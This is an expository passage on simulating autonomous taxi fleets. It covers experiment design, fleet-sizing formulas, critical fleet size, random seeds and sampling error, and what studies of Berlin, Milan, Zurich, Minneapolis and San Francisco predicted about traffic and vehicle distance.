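Before trusting a trained policy, a modeller can test it in a second simulator with different errors, for example by training in OpenHail and testing in SUMO with taxis that stop in the lane. A large drop in performance suggests that the policy relied on something peculiar to the first simulator. The modeller should also compare the policy with a simple rule on the same requests, which is possible in OpenHail because it generates demand separately from the fleet's decisions. The test days should be ones that weren't used to train or choose the policy. Schettini and colleagues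 kept the version of each policy that scored best on five fixed evaluation days. This is a sensible way to choose a version, but its score on those days would overstate its performance on others.

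## How a fleet experiment is set up and measured

A fleet experiment needs a precise question, such as how small a fleet can be while keeping the average wait under five minutes between 4 and 7 p.m. on a normal weekday and serving at least 95% of requests. If the only target were an average wait under five minutes, a fleet could meet it over a whole day but miss it in the evening rush, and an operator could meet it with very few cars by turning away distant passengers.

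### From a question to a set of runs

The modeller starts with a baseline, in which every setting has its expected value. To measure the delay that the taxis cause, the modeller also needs a run without them, in which their passengers travel as they do today. Scenarios then change things the operator can't control, such as demand, and a sweep tries a range of fleet sizes in each scenario. Testing nine fleet sizes from 200 to 400 taxis at three levels of demand, with ten repetitions of each combination, takes 270 runs. The Brussels simulation needed 11 minutes to simulate one day, and at that speed the 270 runs would take about 50 hours one after another. FleetPy keeps the constant settings in one file and the varied ones in another, so an analyst can easily see how two runs differ.

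A study can also keep the fleet fixed and vary demand. *Heuristics for Customer-focused Ride-pooling Assignment* (2021) tested 500 vehicles with 7%, 10% and 12% of Manhattan's taxi demand. At 7% there were enough vehicles for everyone to ride alone, while at 12% many customers went unserved under every dispatch method.

The results of a sweep rarely form a straight line. For one type of electric car that Jacobsen and colleagues simulated in San Francisco, a quarter of passengers waited at least 1,129 seconds with 450 cars. Adding 50 cars cut that threshold to 610 seconds, but adding another 50 cut it only to 590. The median wait with 450 cars was only 325 seconds, so a planner who looked at the median alone would have missed the long waits.

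### A first estimate with Little's law

Little's law, a basic result about queues, helps the modeller choose which fleet sizes to try:

L = λ · W

Here L is the average number of busy taxis, λ is the number of requests per hour, and W is the time in hours that each request occupies a taxi, from assignment to the end of the drop-off. If 600 requests an hour take 20 minutes each, L is 600 × 1/3, or 200 taxis. A fleet of 200 would have no spare taxis when demand rises above average. If the operator wants taxis to be busy 80% of the time, it needs 200 / 0.8 = 250 taxis.

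The weakness of this estimate is that the 20 minutes include the drive to the passenger, which takes longer when few taxis are idle. *Eco-Mobility-on-Demand Fleet Control with Ride-Sharing* (2019) used similar formulas to estimate a minimum of 1,039 to 1,176 vehicles, depending on the routing method. It noted that waits could still be long with that many vehicles, simulated a range of fleet sizes, and settled on 1,200.

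### Why pickups set a minimum fleet size

Suppose idle taxis stand at random points, with ρ taxis per square kilometre. The probability that none is within r kilometres of a passenger is exp(−πρr²). Adding this up over all distances gives the mean distance to the nearest taxi:

mean distance = ∫ exp(−πρr²) dr = 1 / (2√ρ)

If the 600 requests come from a city of 200 square kilometres with 50 idle taxis, ρ is 0.25 and the nearest taxi is 1 kilometre away on average. Allowing for detours and traffic lights, a taxi might cover straight-line distance at 12 km/h, so the pickup takes 5 minutes. The ride and the stops take the other 15. With 10 requests a minute:

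pickup time = 5 × √(50 / idle taxis)

fleet = idle taxis + 10 × (15 + pickup time)

| Idle taxis | Pickup time (minutes) | Busy taxis | Fleet needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 185 | 285 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 200 | 250 |
| 32 | 6.3 | 213 | 245 |
| 19 | 8.1 | 231 | 250 |
| 10 | 11.2 | 262 | 272 |

A fleet needs at least about 245 taxis to keep up with demand, however long passengers are willing to wait. A fleet of 250 is only about five taxis above that minimum, even though it looks comfortable at 80% utilisation. It appears twice in the table, once with 50 idle taxis and once with 19. If a burst of requests leaves fewer than 19 idle, pickups take so long that taxis become free more slowly than new requests arrive, and the number of idle taxis keeps falling. With 285 taxis, the number idle would have to fall from 100 to about 8 before this happened.

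Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl (2017), in *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase*, looked for this effect in data on Uber trips in Manhattan. For a given number of drivers, the number of trips first rose with pickup time and then fell. When too few drivers were idle, cancellations and the share of unserved customers rose steeply. Human drivers worsen the shortage by going home when their earnings drop. Robotaxis don't go home, but long pickups still tie them up. An operator can get out of this situation by raising fares, refusing requests or limiting how far it sends a taxi. With a distance limit, some passengers have to wait to be assigned a car.

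It is less clear how often a fleet would get stuck like this. *Repositioning, Ride-matching, and Abandonment in On-demand Ride-hailing Platforms* (2025) shows that the loss has no upper limit in theory. In its numerical example, though, the loss was about 5% to 10%, and most fleet sizes had only one possible steady state. The risk still matters to a planner looking for the smallest workable fleet, because it is highest near that size.

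### Critical fleet sizes in simulations

Karamanis and colleagues simulated fleets of different sizes in Manhattan, San Francisco, Paris and Barcelona to find the critical fleet size for each. They recorded the queue of passengers without an assigned taxi, which keeps growing if the fleet is too small. Above the critical size, every passenger was assigned a taxi immediately and waited only for it to arrive. Pickup times jumped at the critical size. A formula much like the one above predicted the longest pickup times to within 1.3% in San Francisco, but in Paris it predicted 10.8 minutes, compared with 14.2 in the simulation. The simulated passengers never gave up waiting, so the researchers treat their fleet sizes as upper bounds.

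Below the critical size, the average wait depends on how long the simulation runs. If 600 people an hour request a taxi and the fleet serves 540, the queue grows by 60 an hour. Someone who joins it after one hour waits about 7 minutes for a taxi to become free, and someone who joins after four hours waits about 27 minutes. *Dynamics of Taxi-like Logistics Systems* (Yang and Li, 2018) suggests comparing the target wait with the wait at the critical size. If the target is longer, a fleet below the critical size can reach it with a few more taxis. If the target is shorter, extra taxis shorten the wait only slightly, and better dispatch may be cheaper.

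The critical size also depends on dispatch. On Yang and Li's artificial grid of 10,000 junctions, about 195 taxis were enough when they roamed at random and picked up people they met. When passengers could book the nearest idle taxi from any distance, the fleet had to be about a quarter larger, because a booked taxi drove past other people who were waiting.

The fleet a service needs grows more slowly than demand. According to *Dynamic Spatial Matching* (2021), the best number of spare vehicles in a two-dimensional area grows with demand to the power of 2/3. Serving ten times as many requests then takes ten times as many taxis to carry passengers, but only 4.6 times as many spares. A planner who scales up a small pilot in proportion to demand will buy too many cars. For pooled services, *Collective dynamics of capacity-constrained ride-pooling fleets* (2022) derives a scaling law that could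 give a first estimate for places without a service yet.

All these estimates need caution because idle taxis don't stay randomly spread. Fielbaum, Cominetti and Correa (2026), in *The Increasing Gap Dynamics in a General Spatial Matching Model*, explain that each pickup removes a taxi and leaves a gap. The next passenger is more likely to appear in a large gap, and takes a taxi from its edge, which widens it. In their simulation of Manhattan with 1,500 vehicles, waits initially rose even as the number of idle vehicles rose. The formula that assumes randomly spread taxis therefore somewhat underestimates waits unless the operator repositions idle taxis well.

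### Starting and ending a run

Simulations often start with every taxi idle and the fleet well spread out, so the first passengers get unusually good service. Modellers therefore discard the results from a warm-up period. The 2021 comparison of pooling heuristics started its simulation at 7:30 a.m. and excluded results from before 8:00. To choose the length of the warm-up, a modeller can plot waiting times and the number of idle taxis, and start measuring when both level off. If demand changes all day, they never level off, so it is safer to start the simulation in the quiet early morning.

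A half-hour simulation is too short to answer some questions. For example, if electric taxis start with full batteries that last six hours, even a three-hour run can't reveal a shortage of chargers.

The end of a run can also distort the results. Passengers who are still waiting have no recorded pickup, and leaving them out removes some of the longest waits. The modeller can avoid this by continuing the run until all these passengers have had their ride.

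### Random seeds and repeated runs

A simulator generates its random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed normally reproduces the same simulated day, while a different seed changes things such as ride requests and driver behaviour. One run therefore shows only one possible day. Even if that run includes thousands of passengers, they aren't independent samples, because a single jam can delay hundreds of them.

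Suppose ten runs with different seeds give an average wait of 4.8 minutes, with a standard deviation of 0.4 between runs. The 95% confidence interval is:

mean ± t · s / √n = 4.8 ± 2.26 × 0.4 / √10 = 4.8 ± 0.3

Here s is the standard deviation, n is the number of runs, and t is a standard value that depends on n. The interval runs from 4.5 to 5.1 minutes, so the modeller can't yet conclude that the fleet meets a five-minute target. Forty runs would narrow the interval to about ±0.13 minutes, while three runs would widen it to ±1.0, which is almost useless here.

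Experiments commonly use three simulation runs. Laupichler and colleagues averaged the results of three runs for each fleet size, and *Agent-Based Modelling of Older Adult Needs for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand* (2024), a study of Winnipeg in Canada, also used three. Each Winnipeg simulation took 27 hours on 24 processor cores. But Fielbaum and colleagues repeated an experiment on a small artificial network 100 times.

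The interval covers only chance within the model. If the simulated streets are too fast, more runs give a more precise wrong answer.

### Comparing two policies on the same demand

Comparing two policies takes far fewer runs if both are tested on the same requests. The table shows invented average waits for two dispatch rules on five simulated days.

| Day | Rule A (minutes) | Rule B (minutes) | Difference |
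|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 0.3 |

The waits vary by more than a minute between days, but they are slightly shorter under rule B every day. The 95% interval for the average difference is 0.17 to 0.31 minutes. If the modeller had tested each rule on a separate set of five days and got the same averages, the interval would run from about −0.4 to 0.9 minutes, and the modeller couldn't tell which rule was better.

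Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, give the general formula for M pairs of runs:

Var(average difference) = (Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)) / M

Var measures how much a result varies between runs, and the covariance, Cov, is large when days that are bad under one rule are also bad under the other. If both rules vary equally and their results have a correlation of 0.9, pairing the runs cuts the variance of the difference between them to a tenth of what it would be with independent runs.

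Reusing the seed isn't enough to get this benefit, because many programs take every random number from a single sequence. If one extra taxi uses one extra number, every later event gets a different number, and unrelated drivers start to behave differently. Buffalo and colleagues, who work on disease models, instead calculate each random number from the seed and a label for the event. In a taxi model, the label might be "passenger 317 considers the first offer". Saving the list of requests in a file before the experiment solves the problem for demand, but not for random events during the run.

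Their paper also suggests testing whether runs match by adding a change that should have no effect, such as a dispatch step that draws a random number and ignores it. If the results change, the runs don't match. Averages over many seeds are still valid, but the comparison needs more runs.

### Simulating a sample of the population

To save time, many modellers simulate only part of the population, often 10%, and reduce road capacity to match. Ben-Dor, Ben-Elia and Benenson, in *Population downscaling in multi-agent transportation simulations*, write that until their study, hardware determined the sample size, and 10% was the usual minimum. Even simulations of ordinary traffic may need a larger sample. *Uncertainties of Sub-Scaled Supply and Demand in Agent-Based Mobility Simulations* used 6,105 simulated weekdays to show that samples below 30% distort traffic and the number of people on public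 transport.

Sampling creates an additional problem for taxis because the city doesn't shrink with the sample. By the distance formula above, a tenth of the density makes pickups √10 (about 3.2) times longer, even if road capacity is scaled correctly. In the example above, the full city needs at least 245 taxis. With a tenth of the requests, the same formulas give a minimum of about 35. Multiplying that by ten gives a fleet of about 350, over 40% too many.

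*Effects of population sampling on agent-based transport simulation of on-demand services* (Kagho, Meli and colleagues, 2022) measured the error from sampling in Zurich. The researchers replaced about 700,000 car trips with a pooled service of 12,000 vehicles, then reduced trips, vehicles and road capacity together. With a 1% sample, the average wait was 210 minutes, although they had chosen the full fleet size to keep it within 10 minutes.

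| Measure | Sample needed for an error below about 10% | Sample needed for an error of about 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 40% | 75% |
| Detour factor (travel time relative to a direct trip) | 35% | 75% |
| Average vehicle occupancy | 50% | 95% |

Measuring occupancy requires the largest sample because pooling depends on finding two people with similar trips at the same time. A small sample therefore makes pooling look worse than it is.

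Kagho and colleagues recommend simulating everyone, or at least comparing results with a full-population run to estimate the error. As a compromise, *Flow-Inflated Selective Sampling for Efficient Agent-Based Dynamic Ride-Pooling Simulations* (2024) simulated every pooled ride and public transport trip in a model of Munich but only a sample of private car trips, and let each sampled car use up the road capacity of several. This kept the results for the pooled service unbiased and cut the computing time for assigning traffic to roads by almost half.

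A sample avoids this distortion if it represents a small operator and nobody scales the results up. *Simulating Ride-Pooling Services with Pre-Booking and On-Demand Customers* (2022) kept a random tenth of 202,569 Manhattan taxi trips and used 200 vehicles because that many served about 90% of the requests. This reasonably models a company with a tenth of the market, but it doesn't show that 2,000 vehicles would be right for the whole market.

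### Sensitivity analysis and the ranking of policies

In a sensitivity analysis, the modeller changes uncertain inputs and records how much the results change. *Sensitivity analyses for ride-hailing and ridesharing modelling strategies* (Kagho, Balac and Axhausen, 2022) lists inputs to vary, such as trip density, fares, vehicle capacity and the longest acceptable wait. Speed should be varied too, because when the fleet is close to the minimum size, a small error in speed can make the forecast badly wrong. If rides and pickups in the example take 10% longer, the minimum fleet rises from 245 to 266, and the 250 taxis that gave a five-minute wait can no longer keep up with demand.

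Changing only one input can also hide the cause of a problem. In Jacobsen and colleagues' San Francisco simulation, adding 50 chargers while keeping the fleet at 450 cars cut the wait from 1,129 seconds to 654, almost as much as adding 50 cars did. A planner who varied only the fleet size would have concluded that the service needed more cars.

A ranking of policies is often more reliable than a forecast of waiting times. If simulated traffic moves 10% too fast, waits are too short under both of the dispatch rules being compared, and much of the error cancels. In Karlsruhe, Laupichler and colleagues found that letting passengers walk to a meeting point improved their measure of efficiency by about 10% regardless of fleet size. A city could rely on that ranking without knowing exactly how many vehicles it will have.

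The ranking can be wrong when an error affects one policy more than the other. For instance, a model with fixed travel times leaves out the slower traffic caused by repositioning taxis. This makes a policy that constantly repositions taxis to shorten pickups look better than it should compared with one that leaves them parked.

The ranking of two policies can also reverse when the fleet crosses its critical size. Yang and Li found that a wide booking range shortens waits when taxis are plentiful but raises the number needed to keep up with demand. If the modeller underestimates demand, the policy that performed better in the simulation may fail to keep up with demand in the real city. Testing both policies across the plausible range of demand, speed and fleet size would show where the ranking changes.

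### What others need to repeat a run

Karamanis and colleagues complain that studies with custom-built simulators often describe them too vaguely for others to reproduce. A methods section is rarely enough, since default settings alone can change waiting times. Someone who wants to repeat a run needs the following:

| Material | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Program code and exact version | Rules and defaults can change between versions |
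| Road network after manual corrections | A fresh map import brings the errors back |
| Requests, background trips and routes | Different trips can match the same traffic counts |
| Fleet size, starting positions and battery levels | They affect the early part of the run |
| All settings, including defaults | Stop durations and parking rules affect the results |
| Seeds, warm-up period and sample size | They determine which simulated days the averages cover |
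| Results of each run, with teleports and unserved requests | Averages can hide gridlock and missing passengers |

FleetPy makes much of this easier, because its code is open and it records every request and every task a vehicle carries out. If the real trip records are confidential, researchers can publish an artificial list of requests and their results for it, so that others can at least check the program.

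Even with all these files, the simulated day may turn out differently on another computer. If the dispatcher stops searching for a better assignment after two seconds, a faster computer can check more assignments in that time and may send a different taxi. Limiting the number of search steps instead of the time avoids this.

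## What city-scale studies have predicted

Most city-scale predictions about robotaxis date from 2015 to 2020, before any company ran a large driverless service. Researchers typically asked what would happen if taxis took over all or most car trips. In studies from 2026, they tend to ask narrower questions, such as where taxis should wait between rides.

The results differ widely. In a simulation of Berlin, one taxi replaces ten private cars. In Milan, pooled taxis relieve congestion, while the Zurich study described earlier found up to twice as much driving. A few assumptions explain most of the differences.

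### Berlin without private cars

In *Simulation of city-wide replacement of private cars with autonomous taxis in Berlin*, Bischoff and Maciejewski (2016) used MATSim to simulate a weekday on which taxis replaced every private car trip within the city. The taxis served 2.5 million trips that had been made in 1.1 million private cars. Drivers who crossed the city boundary kept their cars. The simulation left out public transport, cycling and walking, so no bus passenger could switch to a taxi.

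Passengers requested a taxi just before they wanted to leave. Getting in took two minutes and getting out took one. An empty taxi parked where its last passenger got out. The dispatcher sent the nearest idle taxi to each new request. When none was idle, each taxi that became free went to the nearest waiting passenger, even if someone farther away had waited longer. This rule keeps pickup drives short during a shortage, which helps prevent the spiral described in the previous section, where long pickups occupy more and more taxis.

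The researchers tested 21 fleet sizes.

| Taxis | Result |
|---|---|
| 50,000 to 80,000 | Too few taxis, with much longer waits |
| 90,000 to 110,000 | Enough taxis, apart from a short shortage in the afternoon |
| 130,000 | No shortage, even in the afternoon peak |
| 140,000 to 250,000 | More taxis idle than carrying passengers at almost any time |

With 100,000 taxis, passengers waited about two and a half minutes on average. In the morning and afternoon peaks, the average rose to almost five minutes, and one passenger in 20 waited about 15 minutes or longer. Each taxi was busy for 7.5 hours a day, while a private car in Berlin is driven for about 40 minutes. Most taxis still stood idle for much of the day because the fleet has to be large enough for the afternoon peak.

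Bischoff and Maciejewski conclude that one taxi could replace ten to twelve cars. But total driving time rose by 17% because of empty trips, so taxis drove empty for about 14.5% of their driving time (0.17 / 1.17). They suggest that smoother traffic and an end to the search for parking could make up for the extra driving. They could not test this with their model, because it used fixed travel times from an earlier simulation with ordinary cars, so the taxis could not slow traffic.

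### Congestion in Berlin

The same researchers examined congestion in a companion study. Maciejewski and Bischoff (2016), in *Congestion Effects of Autonomous Taxi Fleets*, put taxis and private cars into the same MATSim queues and converted between 0% and 100% of car trips within the city into taxi trips. They also varied how much road capacity an autonomous car uses. If autonomous cars make up a share s of the traffic, and each uses c times as much capacity as an ordinary car, then:

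capacity relative to ordinary traffic = 1 / (1 − s + s·c)

Suppose a street can carry 1,200 ordinary cars an hour, and an autonomous car uses half as much capacity as an ordinary one. If half of the cars are autonomous, the street's capacity rises by a factor of 1 / (0.5 + 0.25), or about 1.33, to 1,600 cars an hour. If all of them are autonomous, it rises to 2,400.

The table shows the average delay between 3 and 4 p.m. as a percentage of the travel time on empty roads. The capacity in each heading applies when all traffic is autonomous.

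| Car trips replaced | Same capacity | 1.5 times the capacity | Twice the capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 13.8% | 13.8% |
| 20% | 15.8% | 12.5% | 11.5% |
| 60% | 23.1% | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| 80% | 31.0% | 9.9% | 6.7% |
| 100% | 50.3% | 9.7% | 5.4% |

If road capacity stays the same and taxis replace every car trip, the average trip in that hour takes 17.6 minutes instead of 13.3. The afternoon peak lasts two hours longer, and speeds on some central roads fall by up to 80%. With 1.5 times the road capacity, trips are slightly faster than today.

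Without a capacity gain, delay also grows faster than the fleet. Replacing the first fifth of car trips adds 2 percentage points to the delay, while replacing the last fifth adds 19. If the first few thousand taxis have little effect on a city's traffic, the next few thousand may therefore still have a larger one.

Maciejewski and Bischoff assumed the capacity gain, basing it on research in which autonomous cars follow each other at gaps as short as 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, and considered a factor of 1.5 a fairly low estimate. But the urban simulation cited in the Bologna platooning study found a gain of only about 16%, which lies between the first two columns of results. Maciejewski and Bischoff write that they can't say how large a gain would offset the empty driving. The "same capacity" column applies to taxis that keep the same distance as human drivers.

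Even that column may be too optimistic. The study simulated about 11% of the trips but gave the streets 15% of their normal flow capacity, because strict scaling works poorly on small streets. Each simulated car therefore had about a third more capacity than strict scaling would have given it. The researchers also say that their delay figures are too low, partly because real drivers exceed the speed limit on empty roads. They add that Berlin is less congested than other cities of its size.

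Simulated autonomous taxis drove empty for 18.8% of their driving time when they replaced a fifth of car trips and for 16.8% when they replaced all of them. A larger fleet with more customers is slightly more efficient because the next passenger is usually closer.

### Lisbon, Milan and Minneapolis

The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental organisation linked to the OECD, published a study of Lisbon in 2015. According to Maciejewski and Bischoff's summary, one taxi could replace ten cars if passengers shared rides, and six if they didn't. If taxis also replaced public transport and nobody shared, one could replace four. These taxis would also carry people who used to take public transport, so the lower ratio doesn't mean they are less efficient.

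Pooling had a similar effect in Stockholm. Bischoff and Maciejewski cite a study in which a fleet 9% the size of the existing one was enough without shared rides, and 5% was enough with them. This is a 44% reduction, compared with 40% in Lisbon. The agreement is encouraging, but both studies assumed that taxis would serve a whole city's demand, which makes it easy to find people with similar trips. Pooling can increase driving when customers are few, as in the simulations of Brunswick and Los Angeles described earlier.

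In Milan, Alazzawi and colleagues asked how many drivers would have to switch to taxis before traffic flowed freely. They wrote the fleet software in Python, connected it to SUMO through TraCI, and used demand they had estimated from mobile phone data. About 50% of private car traffic had to switch before peak-hour congestion fell significantly. If peak demand was about 10% lower, for example because higher fares moved some trips to other times, 30% was enough. They proposed a fleet of 9,500 vehicles, mostly with six seats.

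In simulations, congestion falls in Milan as more people switch from cars to autonomous taxis, but it rises in Berlin when road capacity stays the same. A likely reason is that Milan's simulated taxis pool passengers, so one vehicle can replace several cars on the same street. In Berlin, each taxi trip replaces one car trip and adds an empty drive.

The drop in Milan's threshold from 50% to 30% isn't entirely due to the taxi fleet, because moving a tenth of peak traffic to other hours would relieve congestion even in a city without taxis. The 50% threshold implies that a service with a small market share would do little to reduce congestion, even if all its passengers were willing to share rides.

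Kockelman and Gurumurthy (2020) assumed a smaller market when they simulated the region around Minneapolis and Saint Paul in MATSim. Taxis served 2% or 5% of the region's 9.5 million daily trips, or 20% of trips in the centre. A taxi could serve at most 30 trips a day with an average wait below five minutes, so serving 5% of the region's trips would require at least 15,800 taxis. The service generated 13% more vehicle-miles.

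Trips per taxi are a useful check on fleet sizes from different studies. The Berlin fleet of 100,000 made 25 trips per taxi per day, and the best fleet in the Zurich study made 38. A planner who applied Zurich's figure to the Minneapolis region would buy about a fifth too few taxis.

### San Francisco and the ban on staging

In a 2026 study of San Francisco, Michael Hyland of UC Irvine and colleagues at UC Berkeley and Ajou University simulated 1,700 taxis serving 68,000 trips a day, or 40 per taxi. They varied where and when taxis could stage, or wait at the kerb between rides. Hyland says in *The Robotaxi Curb Dilemma* (Hubbard, 2026) that a complete ban on staging increased the fleet's total distance by 60%.

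The introduction to the same interview restates this increase as a reduction of nearly 60% when the city allows staging, but the two aren't equivalent. If the fleet drives 100 kilometres with staging and 160 without, allowing staging saves 60 of 160 kilometres, or 37.5%.

| | Distance per day with staging | Distance per day under the ban | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ban adds 60% | About 353,000 km | 564,650 km | About 212,000 km |
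| Lifting the ban saves 60% | About 226,000 km | 564,650 km | About 339,000 km |

Autofleet, the company that supplied the simulator, states that the ban added more than 200,000 kilometres to the fleet's distance, an increase of nearly 60%. These figures fit the first row. If the second row were right, the ban would have multiplied the distance by 2.5.

The increase is so large because idle taxis keep driving in the model. Hyland explains that the software sends a taxi without a parking space on short invented trips around areas where it predicts requests. Under the ban, each taxi drives 332 kilometres a day instead of about 208, or about 1.6 times as far. If taxis drive 40% of their distance empty when they can stage, a figure that Waymo gives for ride-hailing in general, the ban would raise the empty share to 62.5% (1 − 0.6 / 1.6).

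A real operator would probably look for alternatives to circling. Waymo points out in Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Speaks* (2026) that it pays for every empty mile itself, so it would have good reason to rent private parking or take some cars out of service in quiet hours. Driving to a distant car park also adds distance, but the 60% is best read as the effect of a ban when the operator responds by circling.

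The study also tested a narrower ban that covered only residential areas and metered spaces. According to Autofleet, this increased empty travel by 5.4%, whereas the 60% figure refers to total travel. If taxis drive 40% of their distance empty, 5.4% more empty travel adds only about 2% to the total. A city could therefore keep taxis out of many kerb spaces without adding much traffic, provided the remaining streets have room for them.

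Hyland expects a ban to worsen congestion, most likely in some of the busiest parts of the city. This is plausible, but Hyland and colleagues did not model congestion, so their study can't show how much traffic would slow or how much longer passengers would wait as a result.

Hyland says Waymo prompted the research by approaching UC Irvine through a group at UC Berkeley and arguing that staging would benefit both Waymo and cities. The researchers and Waymo designed the experiments together, and the researchers made the final choices. The transport campaigner Chris Kucera writes in Streetsblog SF's *Op-Ed* (2026) that Waymo also funded the study.

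Sources disagree about where the study's data came from. Autofleet writes that the analysis used data from Waymo, expanded to reflect future demand. Hyland says that Waymo provided only a rough fleet size, which was already public, and that the parking data came from INRIX and the trip data from Replica, both data companies. Hyland adds that Waymo objected to any wording that might suggest it had supplied data. Sun, in *Dr. Michael Hyland In The News*, published by Hyland's institute, also refers to "hypothetical data". Hyland's account is more credible because Hyland worked on the study and names the suppliers. It means that the 68,000 trips are an estimate of ride-hailing demand, not a record of Waymo's customers.

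Kucera's main criticism is that the simulation measures the effects of a staging ban, which San Francisco doesn't have. A taxi there may already use any legal parking space if it follows the rules and pays the fees. The results are therefore of little help in deciding whether Waymo should get reserved or free spaces. Kucera suspects that a modest fee would still be cheaper for the company than driving empty. Hyland and colleagues' model could test this if it let taxis choose between paying to park and driving on.

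The result also matters outside San Francisco. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo Traffic* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a Waymo spokesperson responded to a report on New York traffic by citing research on the value of kerb parking.

### Fleet management and traffic sensing

Researchers at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, are studying how cities can accommodate taxi fleets without straining public transport and public space. Engineers Online's *Robotaxi vraagt om nieuwe inrichting van de stad* (2026) reports their concern that robotaxis could improve access to cities and outlying areas but may add to congestion without targeted traffic management. In EPFL's *When self-driving cars become socially intelligent* (2026), the transport researcher Kenan Zhang expects taxis to reduce private driving, and perhaps urban traffic, if the service is as flexible as owning a car.

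An autonomous taxi service is as convenient as a private car only if a taxi is always nearby. This requires spare taxis, and the city has to either find room for them or accept more empty driving.

Robotaxis could also help cities manage traffic by measuring it. Wang and Feng (2026), in *RoboSense*, tested this in SUMO on an artificial grid of 25 junctions. They divided each street into 80-metre cells and assumed that a taxi could record the number and speed of all vehicles in its current cell. A simpler traffic model used these observations to predict travel times. A routing program chose new routes for the taxis every 100 seconds, with adjustable weights for fast trips and for covering more of the network.

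The table shows results for traffic with 10% robotaxis.

| Main goal of the routing | Detours of up to 800 metres | Vehicles observed | Average taxi trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast trips | Allowed | 41.8% | 797 seconds |
| Wide coverage | Allowed | 53.0% | 1,023 seconds |
| Fast trips | Not allowed | 41.5% | 764 seconds |
| A mixture of both | Not allowed | 46.0% | 724 seconds |

When taxis made detours to observe more traffic, their trips took 28% longer. The program could instead spread taxis over different routes of the same length. The taxis then observed more vehicles, which improved the predictions and made trips take 5% less time. When robotaxis made up only 2% of traffic, the fleet observed between 10% and 14% of vehicles.

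A regular grid favours this method because it offers many routes of equal length between two points, while real cities usually offer fewer. The program was also supposed to update routes every 100 seconds, but it needed 160 seconds on average to calculate them when 10% of vehicles were taxis. A simulation can pause while the program finishes, but a real fleet would receive its routes too late. If faster software solves this problem, taxi fleets could supply the traffic data that modellers lack on streets without counters.

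### The review of 195 estimates

Farah Naz and Stephen Mattingly of the University of Texas at Arlington combined 195 estimates of how autonomous vehicles would change the total distance vehicles travel. The average estimate was an increase of 5.95%, according to the university's announcement, *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag* (Lopez, 2026). The average was 5.3% for shared vehicles and 6.9% for others. In transport research, "shared" usually means that different people use the same car one after another, so 5.3% is not an estimate for pooled rides.

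Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Self-driving vehicles could widen access while adding traffic* that the 195 estimates come from 26 articles. That is an average of 7.5 per article. Estimates from the same article often share a city, a simulator and a set of assumptions, so they provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests. Unless the analysis corrects for this, an article with 20 scenarios also gets more weight than an article with two.

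An average can also hide large differences. For example, five invented estimates of −20%, −5%, 0%, 15% and 40% have a mean of 6%, but none of them is close to it. Nordqvist rightly warns that the review's figure is not a prediction for every city. Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2026) quotes a much larger possible effect from the same review, that empty driving could as much as double the distance an average city's population drives in a day.

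Mattingly considers even 6% more driving enough to jam important junctions, according to Streetsblog USA. The Berlin simulation predicted a milder effect. When taxis replaced a fifth of car trips, their empty drives added roughly 5% to driving within the city, and the average trip in the afternoon peak took 1.9% longer. But the model probably understates delays, and the same increase would slow traffic more in a city whose junctions are already full. The time of day also matters, since 6% more driving at night would cause little delay.

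### Why the predictions disagree

Much of the disagreement over distance comes down to pooling, empty driving and how passengers travelled before. A simple formula combines them:

extra vehicle distance per passenger-kilometre = 1 / (p · (1 − e)) − a

The share of distance driven empty is e, and a is the share of passenger travel that used to be by private car. The pooling factor p is the number of passenger-kilometres, measured along direct routes, that the fleet provides per occupied kilometre. Without pooling, p is 1. The formula assumes that each booking is for one passenger, that each former driver travelled alone, and that buses keep running as before.

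| Empty distance share | Pooling factor | All passengers used to drive | Half used to drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1 | +0.18 km | +0.68 km |
| 15% | 1.5 | −0.22 km | +0.28 km |
| 40% | 1 | +0.67 km | +1.17 km |
| 40% | 1.5 | +0.11 km | +0.61 km |

Only one of the eight combinations in the table reduces driving, the one with pooled rides, little empty driving, and passengers who all used to drive. The Milan study assumed pooled taxis that replaced private car trips, which matches this combination if empty driving stays low. The Berlin studies assumed passengers who used to drive and now rode alone, and found a moderate increase in driving.

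Zurich's taxis also carried one passenger at a time, but many of their customers had previously used public transport, walked or cycled. This switch is the main reason Zurich's result is so much worse than Berlin's, so the difference doesn't mean Berlin is better suited to taxis. The Berlin simulation would have shown more driving if bus passengers had been able to switch to taxis.

The effect on citywide driving also depends on how many people use the service. If taxi passengers together travel a tenth of the distance that the city's cars drive today, an extra 0.18 kilometres of driving per passenger-kilometre adds 1.8% to total driving, and an extra 1.17 adds 11.7%. A study can therefore report a small citywide increase either because its taxis are efficient or because few people use them.

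Road capacity determines how much delay the extra driving causes. The two extreme results for Berlin, delays of 5.4% and 50.3%, assume the same trips and number of taxis. Rodier, Jaller and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Vehicles are Expected to Increase Driving and Emissions Without Policy Intervention*, summarise simulations of the San Francisco Bay Area in which the distance driven is likely to rise, while congestion may improve or worsen somewhat. A reader who sees only the congestion result might think the modellers expected less driving.

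Assumptions about parking affect the share of distance that taxis drive empty. In the first Berlin study, taxis could park wherever they dropped someone off. This can be a reasonable assumption there because the simulation had removed 1.1 million private cars. At 7.5 metres each, those cars would fill 8,250 kilometres of kerb, while 100,000 taxis would need only 750. The same assumption can be wrong for the first thousand taxis in a city that hasn't given up private cars, such as San Francisco, where they still occupy most of the kerb space.

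Some of these assumptions describe choices a city can make, such as setting the price of kerb space or charging for road use, which Rodier and colleagues find could counteract the negative effects. Other assumptions, such as how closely autonomous cars will follow each other, depend on the technology and its regulation. A study is more useful to a planner if it separates the two kinds, because a favourable result may otherwise rest on a capacity gain that the city can't bring about.

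### Present-day assumptions about future cities

Herger, in *More Traffic?* (2026), objects that modellers assume robotaxis will look like ordinary five-seat cars, leave car ownership unchanged and use streets laid out as they are now. Herger instead expects many small vehicles, including single-seaters a quarter or a third the size of a current car.

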